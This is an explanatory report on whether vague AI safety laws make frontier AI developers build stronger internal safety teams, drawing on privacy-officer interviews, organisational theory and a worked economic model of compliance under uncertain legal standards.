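# Does Vague Regulation Make AI Developers Build Stronger Internal Safety Functions?

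## What exactly is the claim?

Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer's internal safety function is made up of the people whose job is to find and limit the harm its models could do: researchers who test for dangerous abilities, security engineers, and the officers and committees who review a model before release. Laws aimed at this work are new. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models and tracks the rules for them, developers have had to comply with the European Union's safety duties since August 2025 and with California's since January 2026. Similar statutes in New York and Illinois begin to take effect in January 2027. Much of what these laws require is open-ended, in that the developer must deal with certain risks but mostly decides for itself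 how.

Some scholars of regulation think it is useful for a law to state a goal and leave firms to work out how to meet it, because firms then build capable, senior teams to interpret the duty. If the law instead spells out each step, they argue, firms hand it to staff who tick off the steps.

The claim comes from studies of the people who lead privacy work in companies, usually called chief privacy officers in American firms and data protection officers in European ones. In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed American officers whom their peers had identified as leaders. They extended the work to Germany, France and Spain in *Privacy in Europe* (2013), where they suggested that corporate privacy work had changed "because, rather than in spite, of regulatory ambiguity". But they called their lessons tentative, and wrote that formal regulation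 could not by itself account for the differences between countries. The publisher's summary of their book, *Privacy on the Ground* (2024 paperback), is blunter, and attributes the strongest privacy management to the countries with "more ambiguous regulation". This blunter version spreads more easily and would matter most to somebody drafting an AI law.

People who draft AI laws already get related advice. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed barriers, and that regulators should instead require firms to supervise their AI closely but flexibly. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with broad principles under close oversight and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. Both papers address how to design a law when the regulator knows less than the firm.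 A reader could accept either argument and still doubt that vague wording strengthens a firm's safety team.

### One duty, written four ways

People use "vague regulation" to mean several different things. Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI models from helping anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. It could write this requirement in at least four forms, shown below with invented wording.

| Kind of law | The cyberattack duty in that form | What an inspector would check |
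|---|---|---|
| Open-ended mandate | "A developer shall take reasonable care that its models do not materially help anyone to carry out a serious cyberattack." | Whether the care was reasonable, case by case |
| Prescriptive rule | "Before release, a developer shall run the regulator's cyberattack test on each model, and shall not release a model that completes more than 5% of the tasks." | The test record and the score |
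| Management-based regulation | "A developer shall analyse how its models could help with a serious cyberattack, write a plan of tests and safeguards, follow the plan and review it every year." | Whether the plan exists, covers the right topics and matches what the developer did |
| Role mandate | "A developer shall appoint a cyber risk officer who reports to the board, and shall not dismiss that officer for doing the job." | Whether someone holds the post, on the required terms |

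An open-ended mandate states a goal or standard and leaves the firm to work out how to meet it. "Vague" is used here as a neutral description of that wording. The classic American example in privacy is the ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, applies to companies' handling of personal data. A prescriptive rule says exactly what the firm must do. Schuett and colleagues compare a speed limit of 70 miles per hour with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. Drivers know in advance what the numerical limit allows, but they have to judge for themselves what speed is reasonable and may have to defend that judgement afterwards.

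Rules that set a required result but not a method, like the 5% ceiling in the table, also count as prescriptive here. The developer may choose how to reach the number, but the number itself leaves nothing to interpret, and Coglianese and Crum class mandatory performance levels with the other guardrails.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) gave management-based regulation its name. Their paper, *Management-Based Regulation*, sorts rules by the stage at which government intervenes: when the firm plans, when it acts (use this equipment), or when the results appear (emit no more than this). Management-based rules apply at the planning stage. One of the paper's three case studies is food safety. American meat and poultry plants must list the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where they can control those hazards, set a limit for each point, monitor it, correct any breach and keep records.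 The plants choose the limits themselves, and inspectors need not approve their plans beforehand, though they can later find them inadequate.

Schuett and colleagues note that some writers treat "management-based" and "principle-based" as near synonyms. This report separates them because they require different things of the firm. A developer under a bare duty of reasonable care could comply without writing anything down, whereas management-based regulation requires it to produce a document that can then bind it. California's SB 53 takes the management-based approach. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risk, and METR reports that a developer that breaks its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation. The statute leaves much of the framework's content to the developer, which can end up bound by quite precise obligations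 that it wrote itself.

A role mandate requires the firm to have a particular officer, team or committee, sometimes with protected independence. Long before the interviews, German privacy law required firms above a certain size to appoint an independent data protection officer. Such a law can specify the position exactly but give almost no guidance on what the person in it should decide, so it doesn't fit naturally on a single scale from vague to detailed.

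Real statutes mix specific and vague requirements. SB 53 gives developers wide latitude over their frameworks, but requires them to report most critical safety incidents within 15 days, and those that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. It also sets numerical thresholds for a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or injured, or more than $1 billion of damage), but doesn't prescribe how to prevent one. Schuett and colleagues therefore judge specificity one requirement at a time, and consider it an oversimplification to call a whole regime specific or vague.

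Vagueness also varies over time and between levels of law. The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for frontier models, and a separate, voluntary code of practice fills in many of the details. Courts and standards bodies will add more. IAPP's *Developers prepare for uncertainty, look to prior regulations* (2025) reports that Anthropic's associate general counsel, Ronan Davy, told practitioners at a 2025 conference to expect some ambiguity while that happens. A law that is vague in its first year may be fairly settled by its fifth, so researchers studying its effects have to say which period they examined.

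### What makes a safety function strong

The second ambiguous word in the claim is "strong". Bamberger and Mulligan describe the privacy functions they admired in terms of resources, prominence, authority, independence and access to top-level decisions. These reduce to four qualities that an outsider could in principle look for at an AI developer.

Resources are the function's staff, money, computing power and time. One sign is how long testers get with a finished model before launch; the EU code recommends at least twenty business days for evaluators. Rank is how high the function sits in the company, and a good sign is whether the head of safety reports to the chief executive or to the manager of the product under review. Independence depends on who controls the careers of the people assessing risk. A rule that only the board can dismiss the head of safety suggests independence, while a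 bonus tied to launch dates suggests a lack of it. Decision power is the ability to change or stop something the company wants to do. The clearest sign is a release that went out late, or with a feature removed, because safety staff objected and prevailed over the product team.

A company can have some of these without the others. A team of two hundred may write reports that executives are free to ignore. A senior officer may hold a veto but have nobody to run the tests she needs to decide when to use it. There may even be a trade-off, since safety staff inside a product team hear about design choices early, but their careers depend on the people they are supposed to check. Combining the four into one score would hide these differences and any such trade-off.

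Some are also easier to observe than others. Headcounts and reporting lines sometimes appear in public documents, but arguments over a launch seldom do. A count of vetoes can mislead, because engineers who expect a refusal may fix the problem before asking. We would need evidence from inside the company to tell whether a safety function that has never blocked anything is powerless or feared.

Whether a strong function reduces harm is a separate question. Coglianese and Lazer define the effectiveness of regulation as its impact on the social goal it serves, so food safety regulation is effective only if it reduces illness. For a law to have that kind of effect, it has to change the function, the function has to change what the company does, and the changed conduct has to prevent some harm that would otherwise have happened. The second step fails when a firm sets up offices and policies that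 signal obedience but carries on as before, which is usually called symbolic compliance. Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, starts from the puzzle of why women and minorities remain underrepresented, most of all in senior jobs, when virtually all American companies have antidiscrimination policies.

The third link can fail even where everyone is sincere. A powerful cyber team at an AI developer could block a dangerous release and still miss an ability that nobody yet knows how to test for, or attackers could switch to another company's model. Serious AI-assisted attacks could also become rarer because banks and hospitals improved their defences, which would not be evidence that the safety team was effective. The claim about vague regulation covers only the first link, so a law might strengthen the safety function as intended and still leave the public no safer.

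### Stronger than under what?

The claim that vague law produces stronger safety functions depends on what vague law is compared with. There are two possible comparisons, and writers often switch between them.

The first comparison is between vague law and detailed law. Every firm is under some legal duty, and only the wording differs. A fair test would compare the internal functions of similar firms under similar enforcement, some facing an open-ended mandate and others a prescriptive rule. The privacy claim takes this form when it compares the United States and Germany with France and Spain.

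The second version compares vague law with no law. It needs a different test, which could compare the same firms before and after a law takes effect, or firms the law covers with firms it doesn't. SB 53 could allow the latter comparison, since most of its obligations apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But so few companies train frontier models that the comparison would rest on a handful of cases.

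Evidence that vague law produces stronger safety functions than no law does not show that it produces stronger ones than detailed law, or the reverse. A developer might keep 20 safety staff with no law, 40 under a vague law and 60 under a detailed one, so vague law would produce more safety staff than no law but fewer than detailed law. If money for voluntary safety work went to lawyers instead, the numbers might be 50, 40 and 20, and vague law would produce more safety staff than detailed law but fewer than no law. A legislature that has decided to act and is choosing the wording needs to compare vague law with detailed law. One that is deciding whether to act needs to compare vague law with no law, and it would be a mistake to read praise for vague rules as an argument for having no rules.

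An older, related claim shows how easily the effect of vague law can be confused with the effect of new law. In *The Strength of a Weak State*, Dobbin and Sutton (1998) argued that because the US government left the terms of compliance with employment law unclear, employers committed considerable resources to working them out. They used data on when 279 employers set up offices for personnel, antidiscrimination, safety or benefits to compare periods before and after new federal initiatives. To illustrate the difference between vague and detailed law, they contrasted the US, which vaguely outlawed discrimination against disabled people, with France, which told employers to reserve 3% of jobs for them. Dobbin and Sutton said they could not undertake a comparative analysis.

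The "no law" side of the comparison has to include the safety work AI developers were already doing. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024, all before the European and Californian duties took effect. These frameworks set out how a company tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. A well-staffed safety team in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the law strengthened it. One would also need to know what the team was like before the law applied, and how much it would have grown anyway as the company expanded.

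### Wording, enforcement and compulsory posts

Even a clean comparison between countries can mislead if their laws differ in more than vagueness. Two other features of the law could produce a strong internal safety function even if vagueness had no effect. One is enforcement, meaning how likely a regulator or court is to act against the firm and how much that would harm it. The other is a role mandate, meaning a requirement that the firm have a particular role.

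Vague laws can be strictly enforced, and specific ones can be weakly enforced. A court can impose a ruinous penalty for failing to take reasonable care, while a regulator can ignore breaches of a very exact rule. Schuett and colleagues treat enforcement as a separate dimension and leave it out of their scale of specificity. In American employment law, enforcement increased while the requirements stayed unclear. On Dobbin and Sutton's account, civil rights law was ambiguous in the 1960s but caused employers only modest concern, because sanctions were rare. In 1972 Congress gave the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency in charge, power to bring lawsuits itself. Suits under the main employment provision of the Civil Rights Act rose from several hundred a year in the early 1970s to more than 5,000 a year late in the decade, while the government did little to clarify what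 compliance meant. If employers opened new offices in those years, unclear wording alone cannot explain the timing, since the wording had been unclear all along. It might still have mattered, by making the law hard to satisfy without specialists once the risk of being sued had grown.

If the law requires a firm to appoint an independent officer, the officer's presence shows only that the firm complied, not that vague wording elsewhere in the statute led it to create the post. Germany, one of the two countries on the "vague" side of the privacy comparison, had this requirement, and its privacy law was also more detailed than the American standard. To study the effect of vagueness in such a country, researchers have to look at what firms did beyond the statute's requirements, such as giving the officer a larger budget or a say in product design.

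The three can also depend on one another. An unclear duty may move a company only when breaking it is expensive, and a compulsory officer may matter only when the law leaves something to interpret. In that case the effect can't be credited to any one of the three, and the useful evidence comes from places where one feature changed while the others stayed the same. AI law has begun to provide some. The EU's duties on frontier developers applied for a year before the European AI Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, so the threat of enforcement grew while the duties stayed much the same. Illinois requires much the same kind of framework as California, but adds a yearly outside audit from January 2028. The statute requires the auditor to check whether the developer followed the required process, but not to judge whether its models are safe.

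## Why might an open-ended law give more power to the staff who interpret it?

Vague wording in a statute can strengthen a safety team only if it affects the company's decisions about budgets, job titles and vetoes. Sociologists and economists have suggested several ways this could happen. They developed most of these explanations decades ago with factories, personnel departments and negligence law in mind, so applying them to AI developers takes some care.

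### Uncertainty as a source of power

Resource dependence theory, which Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) set out in *The External Control of Organizations*, holds that whoever controls the things an organisation needs but can't supply for itself gains influence over it. Nienhüser (2008), who reviews the theory in *Resource Dependence Theory*, traces it to the idea that one party in an exchange depends on another to the extent that it wants what the other has and can't easily get it elsewhere. The same reasoning applies between departments, so those that can handle an organisation's critical problems gain power in it. Nienhüser's example is the legal department of a firm facing massive changes in the law.

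Under a duty of reasonable care against helping with cyberattacks, the chief executive of an AI developer can't tell from the statute whether next month's release is lawful. A few employees can make an educated guess, because they know what the tests measure, what rival developers do and how a regulator is likely to react. If executives want that guess before they set a launch date, these employees hear about the plans early and can ask for more time or changes in return for their approval. If the law instead prescribed one test and a maximum score of 5%, a junior engineer could report the score, and senior staff would have much less to bargain over.

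In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989), Hickson revisits a theory of when this kind of bargaining works, which he and four colleagues published in 1971. Building on the French sociologist Michel Crozier's suggestion that power goes to those who control areas of uncertainty, they argued that a department has power if it copes with uncertainty, is hard to replace, and does work that other departments depend on. They tested the theory in small breweries and packaging factories, chosen because they all had the same easily understood departments.

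Later studies mostly support it. *Environment, strategy, and power within top management teams*, a 1981 study, found that executives had high power if they coped with the dominant requirement of their industry. Nienhüser also describes Neil Fligstein's work on 100 of the largest American companies between 1919 and 1979, which linked the growing number of presidents from finance departments to the knowledge that companies' strategies and structures had come to require. Fligstein's work is evidence about rank as well as informal influence.

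The mechanism can fail at an AI developer in several ways. Pfeffer and Salancik thought that uncertainty forces an organisation to act only when the organisation also depends on something critical. A developer that loses little by breaking the law can therefore tolerate not knowing what the law means. A developer can also buy its interpretation from an outside law firm or copy a template from an industry body, which leaves the in-house team with less bargaining power.

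The effect also depends on who interprets the law. "Reasonable care" is a legal phrase, and executives may take their questions about it to the general counsel. The law would then strengthen the lawyers, who might or might not pass the benefit on to the researchers who test models. The claim that vague regulation strengthens safety functions holds only if the uncertainty is partly technical, so that lawyers cannot resolve it without asking what a model can do and which safeguards work.

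Departments that are already dominant can also hinder this shift in power. Nienhüser reports the theory's prediction that such departments steer what information an organisation looks for, and may have little interest in publicising a change that threatens their position. A product division that brings in most of the revenue has reason to treat a new AI statute as minor paperwork. If the safety team became dominant, then by the same prediction it might keep the company's attention on the risks it knows how to test for.

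### Why advisers may overstate legal risk

Executives seldom see a legal threat directly. They hear about it from people whose work becomes more valuable as the threat grows.

Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992), in *Professional Construction of Law*, studied this through implied contract, a doctrine that allows employees in limited circumstances to sue when an employer fires them without good cause. They estimated the real danger to employers from published cases in six states, then read what personnel and law journals were telling employers about it. The professionals writing in those journals portrayed a much larger threat than the cases supported. Edelman and her colleagues therefore attribute the spread of new personnel practices in large part to the professions that described the law, as well as to the law itself.

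Langevoort and Rasmussen (1997), in *Skewing the Results*, give two main reasons why a business lawyer might overstate a legal risk. The first is income, since a lawyer who says that a deal can go ahead with careful handling creates more paid work than one who says that it is plainly legal or plainly illegal. The second is blame. If a client drops a plan because of an exaggerated warning, nobody finds out that the warning was exaggerated, whereas a lawyer who approves a plan that a court later strikes down is visibly wrong. They also suggest that ego, worry about being held accountable and the habit of repeating other lawyers' warnings could bias even advisers who believe they are being loyal to their clients.

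Langevoort and Rasmussen suspect that lawyers are most tempted to exaggerate a legal risk when it is "perceptible but not probable", since a large risk needs no exaggeration and a negligible one leaves little room for it. Vague law probably creates many risks in this middle range, because advisers can always imagine a court reading the standard harshly. Vague wording also makes exaggeration harder to detect, since a manager can check a claim about a speed limit more easily than one about reasonable speed. However, Langevoort and Rasmussen offer no data, and they wrote about large law firms advising on business deals. An AI developer's safety staff don't bill by the hour, but they may have other reasons to exaggerate. They compete for headcount and computing power, and they would be blamed for a disaster after a release they had approved.

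*The Cost of Wrongful Discharge Laws* (Autor, Donohue and Schwab, 2006) found that the implied-contract doctrine reduced state employment rates by 0.8% to 1.7%, while two other exceptions to employers' freedom to dismiss workers had no robust effect. Employers may have been reacting to the journals' exaggerated account of the legal threat. Or the doctrine may have imposed real costs that published cases miss, such as private settlements and the expense of keeping workers whom a firm would rather dismiss. Either way, the law affected hiring. This is some evidence that a modest number of lawsuits can accompany a large change in conduct, but it doesn't show whether personnel departments gained authority.

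There is evidence that advisers often play down legal risk rather than exaggerate it. Nelson and Nielsen (2000), in *Cops, Counsel, and Entrepreneurs*, studied lawyers employed inside large corporations, who had gained power and status compared with earlier generations. These lawyers limited their role as gatekeepers, stressed their commitment to business objectives and deferred to managers' judgement about legal risk. Advisers who want to stay involved in decisions may learn to object less often. A safety team that did the same would have higher rank but less power over decisions, and an outsider looking at the organisation chart could easily mistake that rank for strength.

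### How much a firm spends when the standard is uncertain

Economists have also concluded that a firm may spend more on care when it doesn't know exactly how much care a court will demand, even if its advisers are honest and don't exaggerate. *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1984) discusses the legal side. The mathematics is in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), and in the journal article that followed, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

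Legal uncertainty can weaken or strengthen a firm's incentive to take care, depending on which of two effects is larger. It gives a careless firm some chance of escaping liability, which weakens the incentive. But it also means that every extra bit of care makes liability a little less likely, which strengthens the incentive.

An example with invented numbers shows when each does. A firm spends an amount x on care. A court will later decide how much it should have spent, and the firm's best guess is 10. Its uncertainty around that guess follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so σ measures how vague the law is. The court finds a violation with probability 1 − Φ((x − 10)/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. A violation costs the firm 30 on average. The firm chooses x to make its total expected cost as small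 as possible:

x + 30 × [1 − Φ((x − 10)/σ)]

If the firm knows the standard, it spends exactly 10, because spending less would cost it 30 in penalties and spending more would gain it nothing.

With σ = 2, the firm thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the court will require between 8 and 12. If it spends 10, it now has a 50% chance of a violation, with an expected penalty of 15 and a total cost of 25. Spending one more unit cuts that chance to about 31% and saves 5.7 in expected penalties. The firm gains by spending more until another unit saves less than it costs, which happens at about 13.8, nearly 40% above its best guess of what the court will require. The chance of a violation is then 3%, and the total cost is about 14.7.

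With σ = 20, the firm spends nothing. The law is so unpredictable that a firm taking no care has a 31% chance of escaping the penalty, and each unit of spending reduces the expected penalty by at most 0.6. Between these two cases, spending first rises with vagueness, to a peak of about 17.3 when σ is near 7.3. It then declines and, once σ passes roughly 10.8, drops abruptly from about 15 to zero.

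This assumes a penalty of 30. If the penalty is 8, the firm spends nothing even under a perfectly clear standard, because paying 8 is cheaper than spending 10. The table gives the firm's best choice for other combinations.

| Expected penalty for a violation | Known standard | Slightly vague (σ = 2) | Vaguer (σ = 5) | Very vague (σ = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
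| 30 | 10 | 13.8 | 16.6 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 14.9 | 20.2 | 33.5 |

Legislators should worry most about the row with a penalty of 12. Under a clear rule, the firm spends 10 because that is cheaper than paying 12. Under a slightly vague rule, it would have to spend about 12.6 to be reasonably safe and would still face some risk, so it accepts the penalty instead. At σ = 2, the penalty has to exceed about 13.9 before the firm takes any care, compared with 10 when the standard is known. Moderate vagueness therefore raises spending only when the expected penalty is large compared with the cost of complying. With a smaller penalty, it can eliminate care that a clear rule would have produced. The penalty also determines how much vagueness counts as moderate. A σ of 20 reduces spending to zero when the penalty is 30 but more than triples it when the penalty is 100.

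The expected penalty is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance that it is imposed. A fine of 300 that a regulator pursues in one case out of ten belongs in the row for 30, and a fine of 80 pursued at the same rate belongs in the row for 8. Two countries could pass identical vague statutes and see opposite effects because only one of them funds its regulator.

The incentive to keep a safety margin also depends on how the penalty is set. In the example, a firm that falls just short pays the full 30, so a margin is worth having. Calfee and Craswell also consider a rule under which violators pay only for the harm beyond what a compliant firm would have caused. A narrow miss then costs almost nothing, so firms have no reason to keep a margin, and uncertainty can only lead them to take too little care. The basic model assumes that firms care only about average profit. Calfee and Craswell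 show that firms that dislike risk lean further towards taking too much care when violators must pay for all the harm.

They judge the firm's care to be "too much" by comparing it with the level that is best for society as a whole. If lawmakers have correctly set the standard at 10, the extra 3.8 is waste. But someone who thinks AI developers would otherwise neglect rare disasters might welcome the extra care.

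Firms seem to dislike the uncertainty. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, agree that more uncertainty might lead a firm to raise or lower its efforts slightly, but they think it has a larger effect on profits. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), they explain that uncertainty harms firms when enforcement is targeted, meaning that regulators are more likely to pursue those who stray furthest from the law. This helps explain why large, well-advised companies lobby agencies to clarify vague standards, and even accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. A company may therefore work to remove the vagueness that gives its in-house team influence.

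#### From spending to influence

The model predicts spending but doesn't include staff rank or independence. It treats the firm as a single decision-maker choosing how much to spend. The 13.8 could pay for safety researchers, outside lawyers, or a delay to the product. It could also pay for compliance structures that are mostly "window-dressing", if courts give credit for them, as Krawiec fears. A developer might double its testing budget and still have the testers report to the manager whose launch they can delay.

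Suppose we extend the model by adding an adviser who could tell the firm in advance exactly where the court will draw the line. With a penalty of 30 and σ = 2, the advice would cut the firm's average cost from about 14.7 to 10, so the firm should be willing to pay up to 4.7 for it. With a penalty of 8, the same advice is worth less than 0.2. Uncertainty therefore makes an interpreter valuable only if a mistake is expensive. Pfeffer and Salancik's resource dependence theory predicts the same thing through different reasoning.

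In the extension, when the penalty is 30 and σ = 20, the uninformed firm spends nothing on care, yet a perfect adviser would be worth about 8.5 to it. Real advisers are never perfect, and when a law is new, even the courts may not yet know where the line is. Still, a very vague law could in principle lead a firm to pay its interpreters well while taking few precautions.

### When following the rule replaces its purpose

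The second half of the claim about privacy officers is that detailed rules make such staff worse at their jobs. The usual source for this idea is the American sociologist Robert Merton, who called the process the displacement of goals.

In *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), Merton described how people keep performing activities that began as means to an end after they have forgotten the end, until conformity becomes close to an obsession. He later applied this pattern to officials in a text on bureaucracy that also appears in *Sociological Theory*. He starts from the features that make large organisations reliable, such as the division of duties and the use of general rules to sort individual cases into categories. To get this reliability, an organisation trains its staff to follow the rules and rewards them for it. According to Merton, staff come to value the rules for their own sake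 over time, and so they handle badly any case that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee.

This could happen with the 5% ceiling on the regulator's cyberattack test. At first the safety team runs the test to find out whether a model is dangerous. After a few releases, the company judges the team by whether models pass. Engineers learn which tasks are in the test and train the model to fail them. If an employee notices a new kind of attack that the test doesn't cover, the problem is outside her job description, and raising it would delay a model that has already passed. Nobody has broken the rule, but the team now consists of people who are good at running the test.

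This story is plausible for AI, where capabilities change faster than regulators can rewrite a test, but it has two weaknesses as an argument for vague law. Merton was writing about officials and their own organisations' rules, which a vague statute doesn't abolish. A developer told to take reasonable care will also probably write its own checklist, because it can't ask every engineer to work out what is reasonable. Its staff can then become as attached to the checklist as they would have been to the regulator's test. The company can revise its list more quickly than a legislature can amend a statute, but this is an advantage only if somebody has the authority and the motive to revise it.

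Detailed law can also leave plenty to interpret. Tax codes run to thousands of pages of specific provisions, and large companies employ senior tax specialists because few people understand how the provisions interact. The bargaining power that resource dependence theory describes comes from the difficulty of interpreting the law, which can be due to complexity as well as vagueness. A large set of exact rules might therefore give staff a lot of power, even though a single short rule like the 5% ceiling gives them little.

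A detailed law might not give the staff who apply it a reason to think about the purpose of its rules, and on that point Merton's argument matches something in the privacy research. Bamberger and Mulligan put part of their account of Spanish data protection officers under the heading "Rule Bound and Isolated".

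## What did the interviews with privacy officers find?

The interviews with Spanish officers were part of a larger project on how companies manage privacy in practice. When Bamberger and Mulligan published their first results, nobody had studied the subject in depth in the United States since 1994, though many scholars had criticised American privacy law as weak, incomplete and confusing. They published the American findings in two articles in 2011, one in the *Stanford Law Review* and one in *Law & Policy*, and a first analysis of Germany, Spain and France in the *George Washington Law Review* in 2013. The book followed in October 2015 and added the United Kingdom as a fifth country.

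### How they chose and questioned the officers

Between 2008 and 2012, Bamberger and Mulligan conducted more than sixty interviews in North America and Europe. The most important were with the managers or officers in charge of privacy at their companies, but they also interviewed regulators, lawyers and other privacy professionals. First interviews lasted 90 to 135 minutes and were nearly always face to face. The officers explained how their company understood privacy, how it organised privacy work, and which laws, regulators and outside groups influenced it.

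Besides interviewing privacy officers, Bamberger and Mulligan read organisation charts, descriptions of internal processes and training materials, and they talked to managers and engineers who had to carry out the privacy policies.

The researchers found the officers by asking academics, practising lawyers, trade associations, advocacy groups, consultants, regulators and journalists who the leaders in the field were. Most of these officers worked at large companies, some in industries with their own privacy statutes and some in industries without them. Some officers were lawyers, while others came from technology or operations.

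Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed only a small number of officers in each country. The legal scholar Ari Waldman counts nine Americans, though their 2013 article gives no American total. The European groups seem to have been about the same size. The article lists job titles for seven Spanish officers, and the German officers had eight advanced degrees between them, five in law and three in economics.

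### The American officers

In the 1994 study that serves as a baseline, the management scholar H. Jeff Smith looked at seven American companies and found that they had no privacy policy in several important areas and failed to follow the policies they did have. Executives left the subject to mid-level managers, who lacked expertise and dealt with problems as they came up. Smith blamed the ambiguity of American law, arguing that companies that couldn't tell what the law required did nothing until somebody outside forced them to act. He therefore recommended a common set of principles and a government data protection board.

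Congress had still not passed a comprehensive privacy law when Bamberger and Mulligan did their interviews, but the leading companies had changed a lot since 1994. Their privacy officers belonged to senior management, often to the top tier of executives. They took privacy policies to the board and took part in strategic decisions. American law had been ambiguous then too, so ambiguity alone can't explain the change.

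The officers said their companies relied on them heavily because the law was unclear, and that this gave them wide freedom to define their job. One described the instructions from superiors as "a wonderful privacy program and you tell us what that means". The officers treated the law as a minimum. Rules about notice and consent helped little when a product collected data continuously, or when the company planned to reuse old customer data for a new purpose. The officers therefore asked what customers would expect, and wrote company-wide rules that applied even in countries with different laws.

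The privacy officers spent about half of their time dealing with people outside the company, such as officials, privacy advocates and privacy officers at other firms. They needed these contacts to keep up with changing expectations. The contacts probably also made them hard to replace, which is one of Hickson's conditions for departmental power.

Some of the privacy officers had large staffs. One had 20 people who worked only on privacy and directed another 300 who handled it inside business units. A second company had 30 to 40 full-time privacy employees and 400 part-time ones, and a third had about 18 full-time privacy managers, not counting lawyers. All the officers wanted trained people inside the business units, because those people hear about a product while engineers can still change it. In some companies these embedded specialists reported to the privacy officer, and in others to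 other executives.

The privacy staff wrote policies with the business units, whose executives were then accountable for following them. One company gave managers a questionnaire that adapted to their answers and left a record for auditors. An officer at another company would send in auditors after hearing bad reports about a unit.

Even these officers had limited budgets. One said a request for $500,000 for research on opt-in consent would fail because so few colleagues understood the subject. Officers partly made up for this by sharing knowledge with counterparts at other companies, often through the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The officers interviewed were more senior than many of their peers. In a 2005 salary survey that Bamberger and Mulligan cite, half of privacy professionals ranked below director, and only 42% said their department reported directly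 to a top executive.

### Germany compared with Spain and France

Germany, Spain and France all had to follow the same 1995 EU directive on data protection, but each applied it through its own statutes and regulators. Bamberger and Mulligan were surprised to find that leading German companies organised privacy much as leading American ones did. The Spanish and French officers also had reputations as leaders, but most of them had smaller teams and less influence.

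| | Germany | Spain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank and background | Vice president to senior executive; mostly law or economics | Associate to senior executive; mostly lawyers | Varied; law, technology or audit |
| Staff | 4 to 17 people reporting directly to the officer, and 4 to 300 others around the company | A small central team, often in the legal department | Seldom more than one or two people full-time; more than half of the officers had other duties too |
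| Contact with the board | Regular for every officer | Infrequent, often through the general counsel | Direct for some |

One German officer individually trained about 70 business leaders around the world, including board members, for an hour each. Another added a privacy check to teams' applications for software budgets, so that a project got its money only if the privacy staff approved. This check is some of the study's best evidence that privacy officers had power over decisions. In general, though, German law made the officer an adviser, and one officer acknowledged that the business was fairly free to reject the advice.

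A third German officer, a lawyer by training, described writing fifteen policies and guidelines in one day soon after starting the job. They had no effect because the business units had nobody to put them into practice. The officer concluded that privacy work needs a certain number of people, however well somebody at headquarters drafts the rules.

Many German companies fell well short of the leaders. One officer guessed that more than half of companies lacked the data protection officer that the law required. An officer based in another country found out by chance that the company had outsourced its German post to a contractor whose name the officer didn't know. Officers at the leading companies had gained authority and staff only recently. The law requiring their post had not changed, but publicity about data breaches and scandals had made their companies worry about reputation.

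The officers in Spain worked under one of the strictest privacy laws in Europe, and they described their job as largely checking legal requirements. Business units tended to do what the law demanded and no more. One interviewee complained that colleagues considered the privacy problems of cloud computing solved once they learned that the data centre would be in Europe. Engineers in India, Egypt, Chile and the United States could still access the system, so the risk was much the same. This resembles Merton's displacement of goals, because the company met a condition about where the data was stored and stopped considering who could see it.

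The most direct evidence about wording comes from an interviewee who had dealt with customers in both Germany and Spain. German law covered data security in an appendix of about ten short points, while the Spanish rules were much more detailed. German customers questioned their supplier closely about how it protected data. Spanish customers usually wanted only a promise to comply, and didn't ask to see the security document. This comparison is a fairer test than comparing whole countries because it covers a single subject. But it is one person's impression, and German customers may have been more demanding for other reasons.

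Spanish companies responded to their detailed law in different ways. High-tech firms had started to bring privacy staff into product design, with support from their chief executives. The two officers whose companies had the broadest view of privacy both traced that view to American connections. In one case, a senior executive had come from an American company that was among the first to have a chief privacy officer.

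In France, the national regulator, CNIL, gave companies very detailed instructions. These could include the sentences to put in a consent form, or a list of the permitted items of data, such as surname, first name and gender. Officers could ask CNIL about difficult cases, and one said this had always gone well. Over a third of the French companies had no single privacy officer for the whole firm, or had created the post only very recently. One long-serving officer compared starting the job to being alone in the desert.

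However, French privacy teams were becoming stronger as CNIL carried out more surprise inspections and published its sanctions. One recently appointed officer issued two or three formal alerts a year about problems such as unauthorised access to data, and said the company fixed each problem within a month. By that account, at least one French officer had some of the power that the German leaders described.

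The United Kingdom is harder to classify. The publisher's summary of Bamberger and Mulligan's book places it on neither the ambiguous nor the rule-bound side. One interviewee in the Spanish research said that large British companies had no in-house specialist and paid law firms considerable sums to take part in privacy discussions, and that German companies sometimes did the same. The interviewee thought this was better than the Spanish reliance on written rules. But paying outsiders to interpret the rules does little to raise the rank of a company's own staff.

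### The case for ambiguity

German privacy law was more detailed than the American standard, but Germany still counts as a country with ambiguous regulation. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, regulators in both countries left much of the interpretation to companies. German authorities could advise a company but could not issue binding regulations. One officer's rule was to bring them only solutions, never questions. In the United States, the FTC held workshops, published reports and brought selected cases, and companies had to work out the rest. French and Spanish regulators did most of the interpretation themselves.

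Bamberger and Mulligan use this difference to explain the officers' power. They argue that a company that must work out its own obligations comes to depend on an in-house expert. If a regulator supplies the answers instead, the company can manage with a few lawyers who pass them on. Bamberger and Mulligan cite Pfeffer and Salancik as well as Merton, so their explanation draws directly on the older theories.

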